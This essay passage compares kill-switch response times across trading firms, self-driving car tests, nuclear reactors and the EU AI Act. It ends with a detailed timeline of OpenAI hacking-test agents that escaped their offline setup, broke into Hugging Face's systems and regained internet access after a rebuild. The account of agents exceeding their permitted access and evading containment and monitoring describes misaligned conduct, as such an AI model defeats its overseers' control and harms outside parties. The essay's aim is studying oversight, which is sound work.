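A low frequency of activations may mean that a firm has good algorithms or that its limits are as slack as Merrill Lynch's were. The California data suggest a third possibility, that the people in charge have relaxed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that takeovers may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system has not changed. Dixit and colleagues also found the reverse effect. In months when cars handed back control more often, drivers took over more often on their own initiative (the correlation between the two rates was 0.73).

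California eventually dropped the count. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules explains that companies had to report precautionary and routine interventions along with real failures, and that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Manufacturers had lobbied for the change, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but the department's point about precautionary takeovers is fair. The department now asks about takeovers only when the system failed in a way that affected its driving.

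A trading regulator could reduce the ambiguity by collecting the limits along with the counts, and by checking a sample of stops to see whether they were needed. Google similarly replayed 69 driver takeovers of its self-driving cars in a simulator and concluded that 13 would otherwise have ended in a collision. EU firms already need surveillance systems that can replay past trading, so they could estimate what an algorithm would have done if nobody had stopped it. This would be harder than with cars, because other traders would have reacted to the extra orders.

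This problem affects latency less than frequency, because each latency is measured from an event that actually happened. Loose limits still delay the first alert and so lengthen the detection time, and some faults never raise an alert. Trust also matters. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers' reaction times grew with the miles driven.

### The public cases are the disasters

Knight's 45 minutes and Citigroup's 14 are public because the incidents were expensive, and slow stops tend to be expensive. A benchmark based on public incidents can therefore be much too high, as the invented data show. Suppose newspapers reported only faults that lasted more than five minutes. The public would hear about faults 9, 10 and 11. People stopped two of these, after 420 and 900 seconds. The median of those two times is 660 seconds, five and a half times the median for all the human stops.

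Statistical correction cannot make a set of public cases like this representative, because nobody knows how many quick stops are missing. A complete register would avoid the problem from the day it started. Until then, enforcement cases can show that a stop sometimes takes 45 minutes at a large firm and where the time went, but not how long a stop typically takes.

### Counting a switch that people should use

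A risk manager who knows that the regulator counts kill switch activations might hesitate to use the switch. In 2000, some nuclear industry representatives raised the same worry about the NRC's indicator for scrams, which are rapid emergency reactor shutdowns. The indicator counts manual scrams together with automatic ones, and they argued that this could discourage operators from shutting down a reactor when they should.

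The NRC tested a replacement proposed by the industry but kept the original count. The replacement would have counted any unplanned shutdown in which the reactor went from running to shut down within 15 minutes, whatever method the operators used. According to the NRC (2002), 13 plants reported under both definitions for six months from October 2000, and both captured the same eight events. But when staff reviewed all 92 scrams of 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. They also concluded that it would not remove the feared incentive, since operators could still avoid adding to the count by leaving the reactor running.

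The trial did not measure whether operators had ever held back, so the fear remains untested. The main indicator still counts all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the industry's trade association, cites this as a reason to drop a second indicator that covers only some of them. Four of the eight formal questions that plants had submitted about the indicators since 2022 concerned the second one, whose definition was hard to apply. A trading regulator that asked firms to report "emergency" stops without defining an emergency would probably receive similar questions.

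Counting manual and automatic stops in one headline total gives people less reason to delay a manual stop, because waiting for the automatic throttle doesn't lower the total. Canadian nuclear plants enter only automatic shutdowns on the *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* data sheet from the national regulator, the CNSC. Operators then have no reason to fear that a manual shutdown will raise the count, but a trading register built that way would contain no human decisions to time.

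For trading, the better protection is probably to log faults instead of switch presses. If the trader in fault 5 had held back from pressing the switch, the fault would still be in the log, with a longer total time. A firm could hide a fault, but an inspector could check for the larger ones using venues' order records and surplus positions, much as NRC inspectors verify the data that plants submit each quarter. Small faults that no outsider noticed would still be easy to leave out.

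Firms could also manipulate the times. Recording t1 late makes staff look quick, and so does promptly carrying out many needless stops. Software should therefore record the alert time, and false alarms need their own category.

### Whether firms are too different to pool

In the FCA's 2025 review, ten firms that all traded with their own money varied significantly in sophistication, even after FCA staff allowed for differences in size and complexity. Adding brokers and banks would make the group more varied.

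California's data suggest that takeover frequency may differ widely between companies even when latency is similar. Mercedes-Benz reported about 980 takeovers per 1,000 miles and Google about 1.1, so an average of the two rates would describe neither company. The average reaction time after a system failure was 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz and 0.83 at Google, and Dixit and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

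This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a much simpler task. The drivers were trained, sat at the wheel and had orders to take over whenever they felt it necessary. Timing started at the alert, so it left out failures the car didn't detect. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reports that the drivers' average time falls between typical braking times for motorcyclists (0.60 seconds) and car drivers (1.13 seconds). A risk manager deciding whether a burst of orders is a genuine client instruction has far more to work out, and firms probably differ more in how they do it.

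Pooling also gives the most weight to firms with the most failures. Google drove 92 percent of the miles in those first reports but supplied only 165 of the 652 reaction times for system failures. This made no difference there because the two averages matched. In trading, a single broker with an unreliable router could dominate the pooled median. The regulator could publish the spread of firms' medians, grouped by type of firm, and leave out firms with too few stops. Twenty brokers with seven stops each would supply 140 decision times, enough for a rough benchmark for brokers but not for ranking them. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced reports covering more than 9 million test miles and warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

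### Publishing totals from confidential logs

Kill-switch logs can reveal how a firm trades, and a firm that has just stopped a faulty algorithm may be holding shares it urgently needs to sell. Publishing the event the same day would let others trade against the firm. Publishing annual totals without naming firms would mostly avoid this.

The FCA already publishes totals of this kind from confidential reports. Firms must send it a suspicious transaction and order report when they suspect that a trade or order involves market abuse. The FCA received 3,806 of these in 2025, and its table breaks them down by month, asset class and type of suspicion without naming any firm. Insider dealing accounted for 3,124 and market manipulation for 679. Some monthly figures are as low as one.

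Totals alone don't show why the number of reports changed. A-Team Insight's *ACA Insights from FCA 2024 STORS Report (Insider Dealing Dominates)* gives 4,528 reports for 2024, about 16 percent fewer than the year before, which could mean less suspicious trading, less watchful firms or better filtering. When the total fell from 5,926 in 2018 to 5,455 in 2019, the FCA suggested that some firms' "more robust steps" might be the reason, according to MoneyAge's *FCA records fewer suspicious reports during 2019*.

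The regulator has also released, on request, the average time it took to process these reports. The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025) gives the averages in days because staff do not record the hours they spend on each report. It measures from the receipt of a report to the decision to take no further action or the conclusion of a preliminary review. The averages were 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024.

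These figures have the same weakness as the broker's first median. The FCA grouped the reports by the year it closed them, so the averages leave out the 71 preliminary reviews still open on 30 September 2025. A year's average time would rise if staff cleared a backlog of old cases and fall if they left the hard ones open.

A kill-switch total would be more sensitive than a count of suspicious reports, since a firm would be reporting its own faults. The regulator could withhold any figure drawn from fewer than, say, five firms. Other regulators have disclosed much more. The NRC publishes its indicators plant by plant, and California published takeovers company by company for about a decade, although neither had to worry about competitors trading on the news.

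## Whether trading figures can be compared with AI agents

AI agents are software that carries out tasks such as booking travel or buying supplies with little checking of each step. The people responsible for an agent are often not in much the same position as a trading firm's staff. If regulators collected good logs and found that trading firms typically stop a faulty algorithm in three minutes, that figure would be a fair guide to AI agents only where the two positions were similar.

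### An agent with permission to spend

Suppose a traveller lets an agent spend up to €1,000 on a trip, and at 10:00 it buys a €600 flight for the wrong week. The traveller sees the card notification at 10:20 and withdraws the agent's spending permission at 10:21. That protects the other €400, but the traveller has still paid for the flight. A trading kill switch has the same limitation, because it does not reverse completed trades.

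The two cases differ in how far the damage can be undone. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, at a discount, because other firms were willing to buy them. The traveller depends on the airline's refund rules and may get nothing back. If the agent had e-mailed a private document to the wrong person, no refund or sale could have reversed the disclosure.

It is also less clear what counts as stopping an AI agent. RTS 6 specifically requires the ability to cancel unexecuted orders. The traveller could withdraw the spending permission, end the agent's session, change the passwords it uses, or ask the company that runs it to shut it down. Withdrawing the permission would not stop the agent from e-mailing hotels. The term "kill switch" is already ambiguous in trading, where the range of actions is much narrower.

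A trading fault usually shows up quickly in a firm's positions or losses, so the firm can set automatic limits on them. A spending cap can limit an AI agent in the same way, and would work well against one that bought the same ticket 50 times. It would not catch an agent that booked one wrong flight at a normal price. Many of the tasks people give agents, such as answering e-mail or editing files, don't move any money, so a financial limit would not catch mistakes in them.

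Knight had a strong reason to act quickly because it was losing its own money, about $10 million a minute on average. EU and UK trading firms must also have staff watching their algorithms. A traveller using an AI agent may not look at the phone for hours, yet pays for the agent's mistake. The company that runs the agent is better placed to watch it but has less reason to, unless a contract or a court makes it pay.

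An exchange sees every order on its own market and knows which member sent it, so the New York Stock Exchange could reportedly phone Knight within about five minutes. An AI agent's actions may be spread across an airline, a bank and an e-mail provider, none of which sees enough to recognise a pattern. Trading figures would therefore be most relevant to a company that runs agents with its own money, pays staff to watch them and keeps a full log of what they do.

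### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a stop function and logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 14 sets no time limit for using the button. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. It isn't obvious what a safe state would be for an AI agent that has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel.

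Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify risks. It sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, whose logs must include the start and end time of each use. It does not specifically require other systems to record when or why someone pressed the stop button.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Organisations must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, whereas high-frequency trading firms must keep their order records for five years. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial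 law already requires.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

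Trading algorithms are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA described AI-based algorithmic trading as "currently excluded" and noted that the list is reviewed annually. The kill switch requirement for a trading firm that uses AI therefore comes from RTS 6, which does not mention AI. Ordinary shopping agents are not on the list either, and RTS 6 doesn't apply to them, so the Act's logs are unlikely to provide stopping times for many of the agents people would want to compare with trading algorithms.

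### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in July 2026

One incident involving AI agents has a public timeline detailed enough to try out the moments t0 to t4. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents for hacking ability and had meant to keep them off the internet. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. All times below are in UTC.

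The start of the attack depends on what counts as the first faulty action. OpenAI's August technical report dates the first confirmed disclosure of internal data by a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July. Hugging Face had traced the agents' actions back to 02:28 on 9 July, including preparations on another company's platform, according to its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) accordingly dates the start to 9 July.

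The last recovered action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attack therefore lasted about 58 hours from the first disclosure of data, or about 108 hours including the preparations.

Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them at the time. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. The attack had run through the weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

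OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders linked to agents taking the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected internal service offline and rebuilt it, and it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on these and other signs.

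After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer, to check whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, when agents were active inside its own systems. Its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face the following day. Each company therefore made a separate stop.

| Moment | Attack on Hugging Face | Agents inside OpenAI's systems |
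|---|---|---|
| t0 | 11 July, 04:38, or 9 July, 02:28, with the preparations | As early as 9 July |
| t1 | During the attack | 19 July, 12:03 |
| t2 | Probably 13 July | 19 July, between 12:03 and 17:37 |
| t3 | 13 July, before 14:14 | 19 July, 17:37 |
| t4 | 13 July, 14:14 | Between 19 and 29 July |

The right-hand column contains the only interval between an alert and a stop command with both ends timed to the minute. It lasted 5 hours and 34 minutes. OpenAI's log shows further unauthorised actions at 14:43, 15:59 and 16:48. The left-hand column gives t0 and t4 to the minute but is vague about what happened between them, much like the SEC's account of Knight.

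OpenAI's t4 is hard to place because OpenAI staff widened the stop in stages. They began stopping the running tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July they had reported that all work on the main model's family was shut down, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of that model. On 29 July they found one more version from the same family and shut it down.

A further stop may not have been an override. At about 01:30 on 12 July, some 21 hours after the first disclosure of data, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tentatively attributes this to an outside process that ended their runs, but METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did not confirm it. In a log, the stop would look like someone's decisive use of a kill switch,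 but it might equally have been a technical failure or a routine shutdown that happened to end most of the attack.

### Fifty-eight hours and forty-five minutes

Measured from the first disclosure of data, the attack lasted about 77 times as long as Knight's faulty trading. The attack shows that software can act against its operator's wishes for days before anyone stops it, but the ratio does not mean that OpenAI's staff were 77 times slower than Knight's.

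Most of Knight's 45 minutes probably came after its staff knew something was wrong, but OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about the attack until a week after it had ended. In the terms used for the invented broker, OpenAI's decision time is censored, because Hugging Face ended the attack before OpenAI acted. Citigroup is a closer match to OpenAI than Knight is, because most of its delay also came before anyone recognised the mistake.

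A minute of delay did not have the same effect in the two cases. At Knight, it allowed nearly 89,000 more trades. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, fewer than three a minute over the 108 hours, and most of them failed. A person who noticed the attack would have had far more time between actions than anyone at Knight. But a single successful action could expose passwords that opened several other systems.

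Regular US share trading lasts six and a half hours a day, so the faulty orders from Knight's router would probably have ended at that afternoon's close even if nobody had intervened. The agents, however, could work through the night and the weekend.

No single party could see the whole incident. Hugging Face reconstructed it from its own logs and from records the agents had left on the other company's platform, and on 16 July it still did not know which AI model had attacked it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack after finding Hugging Face passwords and keys among files they had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the companies discovered they had been investigating some of the same stolen credentials.

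OpenAI supplied the times of its own response, because METR's investigation did not cover that part. METR has since argued that outside investigators would need complete transcripts and staff interviews, according to The Decoder.

It is also unsettled who should answer for the harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace passwords and keys after an OpenAI test went wrong. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. One reader replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. OpenAI may have had less incentive to stop quickly than Knight, which bore most of its own losses.

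### How far the analogy goes

The best argument for the comparison is that the failures look alike. At Citigroup, 284 alerts reached a screen that nobody was properly watching, and at Hugging Face, several security tools raised signals that nobody combined. Knight had no clear rule on when to disconnect its router, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert that, in hindsight, deserved a stronger response. A company that runs agents could adopt useful practices from the trading rules, such as labelling every action with its source and making sure that one decision can stop everything.

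The comparison is easiest for trading firms that use AI. According to ESMA, some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human involvement. A kill switch cancels those orders in the same way whatever produced the signal, so the time from the stop command to the last cancellation should be comparable with that for any other algorithm. Recognising the fault might take longer, because staff would find it harder to tell a bad signal from an unusual but sensible one.

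Trading firms with trained staff and alarms based on money sometimes need 14 or 45 minutes to stop a system, which gives some reason to expect that most people supervising agents would take longer to detect a problem. But those two figures come from disasters, and typical stops may be much faster. Some agents are also easier to stop than a router connected to many exchanges. The traveller needed only a minute to withdraw the spending permission after seeing the notification.

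The most serious objection to the comparison is that an agent may keep pursuing its task after someone blocks it. Knight's router did not look for another way to reach the market once it was disconnected. OpenAI brought its rebuilt service online at 01:16 on 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked, but agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. If OpenAI had logged the rebuild as a successful stop, it would have recorded a t4 for a stop that did not last.

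A log for AI agents would need to record whether and when the same behaviour started again after the stop, which a trading log can do without. It would also need to record what the stop covered, because withdrawing a spending permission, ending a session and shutting down a model are different events. Times recorded this way could be compared with one another, but they could be compared with trading times only for the part of the delay that both kinds of log measure in the same way. That part will usually be the time between a person recognising a fault and giving the command to stop.
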